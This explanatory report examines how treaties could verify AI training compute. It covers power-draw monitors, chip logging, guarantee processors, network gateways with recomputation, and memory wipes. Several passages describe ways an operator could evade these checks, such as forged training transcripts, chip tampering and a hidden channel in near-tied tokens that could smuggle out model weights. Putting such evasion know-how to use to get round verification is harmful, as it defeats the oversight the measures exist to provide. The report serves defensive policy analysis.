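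The INF parties guarded against a false benchmark by opening one canister of each type. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording of the reference and make sure that the operator cannot train during it. This is difficult because the verifier needs the reference to tell what the chip is doing. The verifier could instead record the declared work on its own chips, but those recordings would have to match the operator's chips. Either way, one session is not enough, because a reference from one day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of decoding on other days.

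The verifier can also test the monitor by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed one of Kimpson's silently failing monitors, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. But the monitor corrupted by 18 windows would have passed, because it still flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training. A good test needs training that resembles the declared work as closely as an evader could manage, so the verifier still has to think of likely disguises, even though the software learns without examples of them.

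### False alarms across 100,000 chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours would be tolerable for a single chip. For 100,000 chips with the same rate, the number of alarms would be

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400 an hour

If each took ten minutes to check, about 1,900 people would have to be working at all times. Rahman and Tajdari's detector would have the same problem. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work, so in a data centre of this size that was doing no training, it would flag about 3,000 chips at any moment. Seismologists in the 1950s similarly had to look for rare tests among thousands of earthquakes.

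Nobody knows whether Kimpson's rate would hold in a data centre. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the only alarm came during that time. The test included just 0.475 hours of declared inference, all of it decoding. When a monitor raises no alarms in T hours, the true rate could be as high as about 3/T an hour, at 95 per cent confidence. During inference, the rate could therefore be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour on each chip, or 630,000 an hour across the site. It could also be close to zero. Real data centres serve many models under changing demand, and a test of one GPU running one small model cannot show how often those conditions would cause alarms.

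If the parties would accept one false alarm a day across the whole site, each chip could cause only one every 2.4 million hours on average. To show this with the same confidence, a trial would need about 7.2 million chip-hours of honest work without a false alarm. That would take over 800 years on one GPU, but 30 days on 10,000 GPUs.

Pooling alarms across chips could make the requirement much less strict. A run above 10^26 FLOP normally uses thousands of chips at once, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips triggered alarms together. If false alarms occurred independently at Kimpson's rate and lasted ten seconds each, an average of about 32 of the 100,000 chips would show one at any moment, and chance alone would almost never bring the number to 100. A verifier that responded only at 100 simultaneous alarms would still easily detect a hidden run on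 1,000 chips, provided that the monitor recognised the run on most of them.

An operator could escape notice by training on only 50 chips. In 100 days those chips would do about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 600 times less than the threshold, so the reference rule could tolerate this.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that false alarms are independent. A software update could change the current drawn by every chip in a building at about the same time. Kimpson's monitor flagged 0.1 per cent of idle windows on one day and 9 per cent on the next, with the same chip and probe. If 100,000 idle chips all changed in that way, about 9,000 could have a flagged window at the same moment, and the site would look as if a large training run had begun. Pooling averages out independent errors but not shared ones, just as extra tests at Semipalatinsk could not correct a wrong value for the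 bias between test sites.

A verifier could also pool the measurements themselves by putting one sensor on the power supply to a whole rack. During a large training run, the chips' currents rise and fall together, so the combined swing grows in proportion to the number of chips. The swings of chips doing unrelated work partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. In a rack of 64 chips, synchronised training would stand out eight times more clearly than on a single chip. But the sensor would probably miss one chip training among 63 that were not, and an operator could try to hide training by keeping its chips out of step.

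The evidence on groups of chips is limited. Kimpson did not test a single probe on several GPUs, and cites only a simulation in which a detector found hidden training in a data centre's total power. Rahman and Tajdari recognised at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over as many as eight GPUs. The chips had to exchange data, which gave the detector additional signals, and a verifier could also monitor those exchanges directly. But each GPU had its own set of readings, and a test on eight chips cannot show how often 100,000 together would raise false alarms. Measuring that would require taking readings from thousands of chips for weeks while they served real customers.

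## Chips designed to prove what they computed

A sensor that measures a chip's electrical current from outside provides only indirect evidence of what the chip is computing. The chip's memory holds the weights and instructions, so a record made on the chip could be much more exact. But because the inspected party owns the chip, the verifier needs a reason to trust that record.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally log what is in their memory, so that inspectors could check the logs later. Another proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would add a small second processor that checks an AI chip's work while the chip is running.

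### Hashes, keys and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with that hash. An operator who hands over a file's hash has therefore committed to that file without revealing it.

A chip signs messages with a secret key, as the sealed seismic stations do, and the manufacturer certifies the public key that others use to check the signatures.

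Secure boot restricts which firmware a chip can start, firmware being the low-level code that operates the chip's parts. When the chip powers up, it checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and stops if the signature is missing or wrong. Rollback protection also makes the chip reject older firmware versions, which might lack a feature that a treaty requires.

Attestation combines these. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes its use in a system from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI models in isolated hardware. A server sends the machine a single-use number. The machine returns a signed statement containing that number and a measurement of the software it is running. The server checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks the number, because an operator might otherwise replay an old statement. If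 all the checks pass, the server releases the key that decrypts a model's weights. A treaty verifier could use the same exchange to confirm that a chip is running agreed logging firmware.

### Shavit's logs and transcripts

The scheme that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes relies on the fact that a chip used for training always holds recent weights. Large models don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the weights, which engineers call a shard. The checks would work like this:

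1. At random times, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the firmware briefly halts the chip and copies the shard to the operator's storage. It also calculates the shard's hash and keeps it in memory that only the firmware can write to.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run. This contains the training data in order, the settings, the number that fixed the run's random choices, and copies of the full weights from several stages.
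3. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from a register of all chips. They examine those chips, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the operator produces the matching transcript, and the verifier checks that the training it describes leads to those weights.
5. The verifier works out the size of the run from the transcript and looks for a matching declaration.

The timing has to be random because an operator who knew when the next copy was due could load harmless weights just before it. A shard makes a good fingerprint because it contains millions of values or more, all of which depend on the data, the settings and the random choices. The operator would not have to publish any of this. It would first give the verifier only hashes of the transcript, and the verifier would later re-run short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust.

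Inspectors do not need to enter the data centre either. The operator could remove the storage from a server and send the chips to a neutral site.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a fraction f of all chips carry evidence of an undeclared run, and inspectors choose s chips at random. The chance that they find at least one of the incriminating chips is

1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1 per cent of chips carry evidence and inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one that does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The chance is about the same for a stock of 100,000 chips or 10 million, as long as 1 per cent of them carry evidence.

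Inspectors could therefore easily catch a large run even in a worldwide sample. The earlier example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP used 145,000 chips, about 0.7 per cent of the world's 20.2 million. If all of those 145,000 chips carried evidence, inspectors would need to examine about 416 chips from the worldwide stock to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same 100 days would need only 290 chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 209,000 for the same chance.

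Shavit estimated how many inspectors an intermediate case would need. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. This assumes a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

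Not every chip in a run will carry useful evidence. If chips make one log every ten days on average, each has a 95 per cent chance of making at least one in 30 days. But a log is evidence against the operator only if the run had already passed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP when the chip made it. If an operator stopped just above the threshold, hardly any chip would hold such a log. Shavit therefore claims to detect only runs of at least twice the threshold. States that wanted to catch every run above 10^26 FLOP would have to require declarations for runs above 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

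Missing chips are a harder problem. In the example with 300 chips, inspectors would expect to draw only three that carry evidence. An operator who could pass off those three as lost or destroyed would avoid detection. Shavit suggests an investigation if one owner loses a large number of chips, but three in 300 might look like ordinary losses. A verifier would have to inspect the remains of broken chips and treat each missing one as a possible violation.

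### What Shavit's scheme assumes

The chips must have been running the logging firmware all along. An operator might install it just before an inspection, so the chips would have to attest before then that they were running it. The verifier must also trust the company that signs the firmware, because a chipmaker working with its own government could sign a version that skips the logging. Nvidia has already used firmware to control commercial chips in this way, limiting cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs.

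The register of chips must also be complete, so Shavit would track chips from the factory to the final owner, including the silicon wafers and unfinished chips that travel between plants. Several companies could pool their chips for one secret run, each contributing a small share, so an international verifier would have to treat all the world's chips as one stock.

The assumption about honest records is the weakest. Computer scientists had already developed "proof of learning", a way for a developer to show that it trained a particular model, and other researchers had found ways to fool it. Shavit's verifier has a harder task, because a cheater knows the true history of the training run, and a state might use more computation to forge a transcript than it used for the training. Shavit leaves the search for a secure method to future work.

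One partial defence is to require every run to start from random weights that the operator can regenerate for the verifier, which would stop the operator from reporting one long run as several short ones. Another is to have the operator log a hash of the training data and settings before the run starts. To cheat, the operator would then have to invent a false history before knowing which weights the chip would record. Logging the data in advance is hard with reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts at tasks become training data during the run.

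Many AI chips also do work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to recognise training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from logging, and the scheme would not prove what they computed. The current sensors tested in 2026 might show which exempt chips to examine more closely.

### A second processor beside the AI chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, set out an early version of the other design. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it for ARIA, a British research funding agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). They would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that can read everything going in and out. This processor could sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP" without disclosing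 the exact number or anything else about the model.

Counting the operations behind one model is difficult when thousands of chips exchange results. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each guarantee processor keep a list of the chips whose work could have influenced its data, with the number of operations each has done. A processor would send its list along with its data, and the receiving processor would merge that list with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip.

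Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. A single running total would add B's reported 3,000 to A's own 2,000 and give 5,000. A list with a separate count for each chip records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

This method could help with reinforcement learning, where a verifier outside the building cannot tell which inference feeds back into training. The list would include the operations behind any attempt that reached the chips updating the weights, even if the attempt was made in another data centre. The list might miss failed attempts that the operator discarded without sending them to those chips.

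An operator could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as new data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for large amounts of outside data, or make the operator wait before using it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait, they calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months.

### Changing the rules

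The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough of the agreed parties had signed them, for instance five out of seven. Its design and software would be public, so each party could inspect them and compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. The parties could also buy three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, run them side by side and accept the result that most of them gave. The signatures would need the same precautions as those of the seismic stations, since someone could use Simmons's hidden channel to leak secrets in them.

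If the processor only issues statements about past work, owners can install updates when they like, because each statement identifies the rules it refers to. Enforcing a new rule would require the processor to stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Petrie and colleagues give the example of renewing the licence every three months.

If the United States and China both had to sign each licence, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. Petrie and Aarne suggest guaranteeing a slower, basic mode of operation that nobody could revoke. But nobody could fix a security flaw in that mode without the users' cooperation.

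Joint approval also slows repairs to the rest of the software. A state that had found an exploitable flaw could refuse to sign the fix. Petrie and Aarne would allow different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update, but the parties would still have to agree on which updates count as repairs.

### The enclosure

An enclosure is tamper-evident if opening it leaves a trace that an inspector can find. It is tamper-responsive if sensors detect the intrusion and immediately erase the signing key or destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification. Such an enclosure would suit the reference rule, which only requires states to declare large runs. A treaty that had to stop a state from openly breaking the seals and using the chips as it liked would need enclosures that disable the chips.

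Makers of secure electronics wrap small devices in a fine conducting mesh and measure its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts it. The device's cryptographic key can depend on those properties, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. AI chips are harder to enclose because they get hot. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so its enclosure must let air or liquid through while keeping tools out.

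Repairs are another difficulty. Sealing a whole rack of 72 chips would require less redesign than sealing each chip. But at the interruption rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a rack of that size would have an interruption about every 29 days. Not every interruption needs a repair, but a sealed rack would need spare chips inside.

### What exists in late 2026

Companies already sell some of the necessary parts. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's GPUs have supported confidential computing, including attestation, in hardware since the H100 generation. However, some components of this system are proprietary and undocumented, so a rival state could not fully audit them. Nvidia and AMD are now extending encryption and attestation to whole racks, but according to VentureBeat, it is an open question whether the attestation will work as claimed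 in production.

OPAQUE reports running its exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU.

Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip that stores its identity and controls secure boot. Shavit recommended open designs of this kind in 2023. Caliptra has also reached commercial products. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells a component for Caliptra, reports in a press release that the company ASPEED uses Caliptra in server management chips. Petrie and Aarne considered such chips as a place for the guarantee processor because operators can replace them fairly easily. But the main flow of data doesn't pass through them, so an attacker could more easily feed them false readings.

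Nobody appears to have built a complete version of either design. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power, which does much less than a processor that reads all of a chip's data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) still listed on-chip monitors and tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips as proposed solutions. The company TamperSec says in a job advertisement posted by jonathan h that it is developing such enclosures.

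AMD has announced what may be the most relevant new product, a layer of sensors bonded to the back of a chip. The chip will not start if somebody tampers with the layer or removes it. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips to protect from physical attacks* reports that samples are due in the second half of 2027. The chips are for uses such as defence systems and networking, not for training large models, and AMD does not claim that they are tamper-proof.

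Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that an outside team could develop a working flexHEG system for $10 million to $100 million. Their plan has four parts:

| Part | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of the computation | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of that record | 4 for basic checks, at least 10 more for advanced ones |

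That adds up to between 42 and 92 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. If the parts fitted easily into existing hardware, deployment could follow within two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait for chipmakers to redesign their products. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unachievable.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies counting operations on the chip as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Current Nvidia chips have operation counters, but engineers designed them to help find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying the counts.

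### An owner with a state's resources

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken commercial attestation. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from somebody who has extracted the chip's key. A state that owns a data centre has unlimited time with its chips and can hire specialists. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate.

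Shavit accepts that an owner can get past the firmware, but relies on inspectors to notice the damage. If they miss some of it, they must sample more chips. For example, if 1 per cent of chips took part in the secret run but inspectors recognise only one tampered chip in ten, f falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A sample of 300 chips would then have only a 26 per cent chance of exposing the run, and inspectors would need about 3,000 chips to bring the chance back to 95 per cent.

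Tampering on this scale would still be a large project. If a technician needed one day to open a chip's enclosure and reseal it without a trace, 145,000 chips would keep about 600 people busy for a year, and any of them might reveal the tampering. For this reason, Ansari argues that verifiers should aim for tamper evidence, as the IAEA does, rather than for chips that nobody can break.

The argument is weaker for attacks that need no tools. A software flaw or a defect planted at the factory could affect every chip of a given type, and an attacker could exploit it without leaving marks. Inspecting more chips would not help, because they would all look normal. An open design would make planted defects easier to find. Independent sensors would also help, because an attacker would have to falsify the sensors' readings as well as the chip's log.

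Petrie and Aarne suggest several other remedies, including seals, cameras, and a regular signal from each chip that its enclosure is intact, with an inspection if the signal stops. They also expect intelligence agencies to look for attempts at evasion. These measures resemble the IAEA's practice at declared nuclear plants and, like it, are weak against undeclared facilities.

FlexHEG has more to protect from a determined state than Shavit's scheme does, because its guarantee processor must withstand attack during every run. Shavit's inspectors only need to find one chip with an authentic log or visible damage, but they also need a reliable way to check transcripts. FlexHEG largely avoids that problem by recording the computation as it happens.

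### Replacing the chips already sold

Many chips in use lack the security features that either design needs. Chipmakers could not simply add a guarantee processor to a finished chip's silicon, so most of the gain would have to come from new chips.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would take one to four years to add the necessary parts to all leading designs. Using figures from Epoch AI, they expect another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for training the most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if chipmakers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and about four years for deployment, which would put completion between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035 with the same start date.

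Sales figures suggest a similar delay. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had the new features, the share of computing power from chips without them would halve every ten months, falling to 10 per cent after 33 months and 1 per cent after 66.

At that growth rate, each year of delay multiplies the amount of computing power without these features by 2.3, so after four years it would be 28 times today's amount. Petrie and Aarne doubt that such growth can continue long past 2030, because it would use a significant part of the world's electricity. If sales slowed, though, old chips would also stay important for longer.

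Old chips remain even as their share falls. If production of unmonitored chips stopped today and owners scrapped half of the remaining ones every three years, it would take about 21 years for the 20.2 million to fall below the 145,000 needed for the example run. Most owners would probably find the oldest chips too expensive to operate long before then, but a state planning a secret run might be willing to pay for the electricity.

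Chipmakers might be able to add logging to some existing chips with a firmware update. Petrie and Aarne note that each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors that manage the chip, and at least one of them can read all of the GPU's memory. An update would be much quicker than replacing the hardware, but it would depend on Nvidia's cooperation and on the security already built into the chip. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to upgrade some older chips or even find them.

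## Adding verification equipment to data centres already built

A retrofit that leaves the chips unchanged and monitors the cables would not depend on the chipmaker's firmware. An operator who trains a model in secret gains little until the model, or something it produces, leaves the building. The verifier therefore checks that the declared work accounts for all the data going out.

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On optical fibre, the tap can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together so that some of the light crosses into the second strand. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) compares two places to put taps. The data centre's outside connection carries customers' questions, the model's answers and the operator's instructions, and tapping it would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre.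 Tapping the optical links between the machines inside would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. Those links carry so much data that the taps would probably have to record random samples. Many connections inside a rack are copper, so optical taps don't work on them.

### Recording everything that leaves

The most detailed design for the outside connection is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues describe in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. All traffic passes through the gateway, which hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter on the cable to the verifier gives the operator a copy of everything sent, so the operator can calculate the same hashes and confirm that nothing else is reaching the verifier.

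The gateway also has to stop hidden messages. Network messages contain fields that the sender can fill more or less freely, and an operator could hide data in them, much as Simmons's seismic station could hide data in its signatures. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. If one side chose the numbers alone, it could hide a message in them too, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also releases messages on a fixed schedule, because data could be encoded in the gaps between them.

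The hashes could reveal what the messages contain. If one hash covered a single word, the verifier could hash every word in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. The gateway would therefore hash many messages together.

Nobody has reported building this gateway. The designers' simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical outside link carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. The components are more advanced than the simulation suggests. The German stock exchange uses 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to record and timestamp trading traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a switch that removes hidden messages from network traffic at high speed. Unlike those devices, which only had to satisfy one owner, the gateway has to satisfy two rivals.

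### From the declaration to the second run

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes what would happen after the recording. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to find its mistakes.

The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which piece of work. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, the gateway's designers estimate that a year of outgoing data would be at most about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the site's cost. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data, along with the model and the settings, to a sealed room inside its own data centre. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, rerun the work and compare the results.

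Both sides have to accept the result, but each can rely on a computer it trusts. Cankaya recommends at least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and a verdict is released from the room only if they agree. Cankaya prefers this to a jointly trusted chip because nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

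Fast, untrusted GPUs can do the heavy calculations. A small trusted computer gives them the inputs but not the answer the operator claimed, so a corrupted GPU lacks the information it would need to fake a matching result.

### How much work to check

The arithmetic is the same as for Shavit's chip inspections. If the verifier checks a random fraction p of all recorded work, and a violation recurs n times, the chance of catching it at least once is

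1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to a site with 100,000 GPUs, assuming the checking equipment needs ten times as much computing power as the original work.

| Share checked | GPUs' worth of checking equipment | Caught if it recurs 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Almost certain |

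Spot checks would probably miss a single forbidden computation, but a large training run repeats the same kind of work many times. If 1,000 chips trained for 100 days and each left one false record a minute, they would leave 144 million false records. Checking one record in a million would turn up about 144 of them.

The calculation assumes that the hidden work leaves records to sample. If chips train without sending anything out, the gateway has nothing to hash. The verifier would have to notice that the declared work doesn't account for all of the site's computing capacity.

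### Why the second run may not match

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU divides long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once.

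These tiny differences can change a model's answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses the scores and a random number to choose one. When two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digit of a score can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then be different.

A verifier can handle this by having the operator record the random numbers, recalculating the scores for the text the operator actually sent, and accepting any token that rounding could explain. But an operator could use the near-ties to send a code. The gateway's designers cite an estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token, compared with about 17 bits if nobody checks. For 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel could carry

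200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

A one-terabyte model (8 × 10^12 bits) could be copied out of the building in just over two days, compared with about 20 minutes without any checks. This is a worst case, in which every GPU runs at full speed and the operator controls every answer. Still, a two-day delay would hardly matter to someone who had spent months training the model.

The best remedy would be to remove the tolerance. If the operator logs the chip type, the software versions, the number of requests handled together and how the model was divided among chips, the verifier can repeat the additions in the same order. Cankaya has done this for one small language model, using software that imitates the GPU's arithmetic, but has not optimised the software for speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results for a large model however the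 operator groups the requests.

This may not work for everything a data centre does. A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent a match, and that any update might introduce one. After Cankaya replied, the commenter dropped the objection for inference but not for training, where each step starts from the state left by the previous one. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. Under the reference rule, recomputation could therefore help show that a site declared for inference does only inference, but it could not yet confirm the size of a declared training run.

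### When a check fails

If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. If the data match but the second run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied, or a hardware fault or a wrongly recorded setting may have caused the difference. If the trusted computers produce conflicting results, they release no verdict and the two sides have to investigate.

*Verde* (2025) describes a method that would help to find why two runs of a long computation differ. It narrows a dispute over the results to a single step, and then to a single operation within that step, so a referee needs to repeat only that operation. This shows where the runs diverged but not whether somebody caused the difference on purpose.

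There could be many innocent mismatches. Cankaya's example site of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier checked 0.1 per cent of them and one check in a million failed through an ordinary fault, it would find about 17 unexplained failures a day. Commenters on the draft feared that a cheat could hide among such false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. The draft says the two sides need an agreed procedure for telling faults from cheating but doesn't supply one, and that procedure may be the hardest part of the system to negotiate.

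### Limiting the traffic between machines

Training usually requires much more communication between machines than inference does. In a common arrangement, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After each step, the groups combine the changes they have calculated, one for each weight, so that all copies stay the same. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per change, each group has a terabyte to share.

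In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Joshua Clymer (2026) considers a check based on how much more data racks need to exchange for training than for inference. The fast cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second, so they can move a terabyte in 2.5 seconds. Clymer estimates that a rack doing inference needs to take in only about 20 kilobytes of text a second. Governments could therefore have the fast cables unplugged and limit each rack to 100 kilobytes a second. Sending one terabyte would then take 116 days, and a training run needs thousands of such exchanges.

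A limit this strict would also block services that send images or video. It would stop declared training too, so the reference rule could apply it only at sites that operators had declared for inference.

The main objection is that reinforcement learning needs less of this traffic, because the machines on which the model attempts its tasks mostly exchange text. A traffic limit might therefore hardly slow reinforcement learning, especially if a state also had a small stock of hidden chips. Developers are also finding ways for machines to exchange updates less often in ordinary training. Clymer concluded that the existing prototypes would probably be ineffective.

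Clymer also proposed stronger checks and thought that any one of these would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

- The verifier accounts for more than 95 per cent of a site's computation or memory, by measuring how much the declared work needs and comparing that with the site's capacity.
- The operator erases the machines' memory every few minutes, and the verifier confirms it.
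- Recomputation becomes accurate enough that less than 0.01 per cent of the output could carry hidden data.

When Clymer first wrote the document, nobody had demonstrated any of these at the required level. In a later note, Clymer said they looked feasible on short notice and expected prototypes of some within months.

The gap is easiest to measure for recomputation. A limit of 0.01 per cent would allow about 0.0017 hidden bits per token, roughly 60 times less than the figure used in the gateway design. At the design's example site, removing a terabyte would take about four and a half months instead of two days. Software that repeats inference exactly might meet this limit. Accounting for 95 per cent of a site's capacity may be awkward because customer demand varies, and an honest operator with many idle chips would have to show that they were idle.

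Even the stronger checks might work only for a while. They rely on training needing more communication than inference, and new algorithms could reduce that difference. Clymer guessed that developing such algorithms would take at least a year, unless AI systems greatly sped up the research.

### Proving that a memory is empty

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has tested part of the memory check. The firm's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the verifier sends the machine a starting number. The machine uses it to calculate a long series of numbers that fills its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each answer. A machine that kept something else in its memory would have to recalculate the missing numbers, which would take too long.

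The firm built a working version on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. It overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's 2 gigabytes of working memory, as well as an attached disk. Engineers also measured how fast a server processor and an Nvidia H200 GPU could calculate the numbers. From this they estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. (They had published other results first and corrected them after finding that they had left out part of the security requirement.)

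Disks are much slower. In the firm's test, filling a one-terabyte disk took about 95 minutes, and a GB200 system with 15 terabytes could take over 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once or moving the disks out of the trays might help. But even the 43-minute estimate is far too long to meet Clymer's target of a wipe every few minutes.

The wipe also has to be almost complete. Clymer calculates that a one-gigabyte model would fit into 0.005 per cent of the memory of a rack with 100 large GPUs. Amodo Design expects to leave less than one gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) unwiped, but has not yet shown this on a full system. The wipe would also have to cover all the machines at the same time, or the operator could move hidden data from one to another.

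Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the firm is also preparing a pilot of the wider system, which would combine network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. Much of the other engineering has barely begun. *Fides*, an independent project that has built a software testbed for the same approach, reports that Amodo Design reviewed 17 areas of work and rated four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track.

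### Retrofits compared with new chips

Speed is the main advantage of retrofits. Cankaya aims for a system that states could deploy within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. Replacing most existing chips with ones that have guarantee processors would take roughly four to eight years. However, the state of the prototypes suggests that developing a retrofit would take much longer than installing it. Clymer thinks a retrofit could still give governments time to develop more robust security features inside chips.

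Retrofits require less trust in the chips but more control over the building. Inspectors would have to make sure that no cable bypassed the gateway and that nobody carried a disk out. They would also have to check for data leaking through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya thinks that stopping such leaks completely is unrealistic but that limiting them to around a kilobit a second is achievable. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 250 years. If the guards and sensors work as intended, far more data could therefore leak through the rounding tolerance than through these physical routes.

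A guarantee processor would travel with its chip, whereas a gateway protects only the building where it is installed. Training across several data centres would be difficult to monitor, because the links between them would carry enormous amounts of data and run through places that are hard to guard. An undeclared data centre would have no gateway, so Cankaya accepts that the system needs separate tracking of chips.

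The retrofit would require the operator to compromise most on secrecy. Confidential data, including model weights and customers' messages, would never leave the site, but the verifier's own computer would process them in the sealed room. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A deliberate fault could send the verifier one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. A guarantee processor would instead keep the data inside the operator's own hardware and release only a signed statement.

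A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the verifier's computer by letting the operator prove cryptographically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. One existing system takes about 803 seconds on a GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. That is extremely slow, but proving only a sample of requests makes the method more practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests at a 200,000-GPU site broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs. Existing proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet made them reproduce a GPU's rounding efficiently enough for this purpose.

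## Location checks on exported Nvidia chips

Gateways, sealed rooms and guarantee processors are still designs or prototypes. A location check proves much less, but Nvidia already offers one, and by December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring something similar for advanced chips sent abroad. Such a check could help find missing chips, but it can't show whether a chip is training a model.

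### Distance from delay

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server sends a message to a chip and the reply arrives t milliseconds later. The signal has covered the distance twice, so the chip is at most

150 × t

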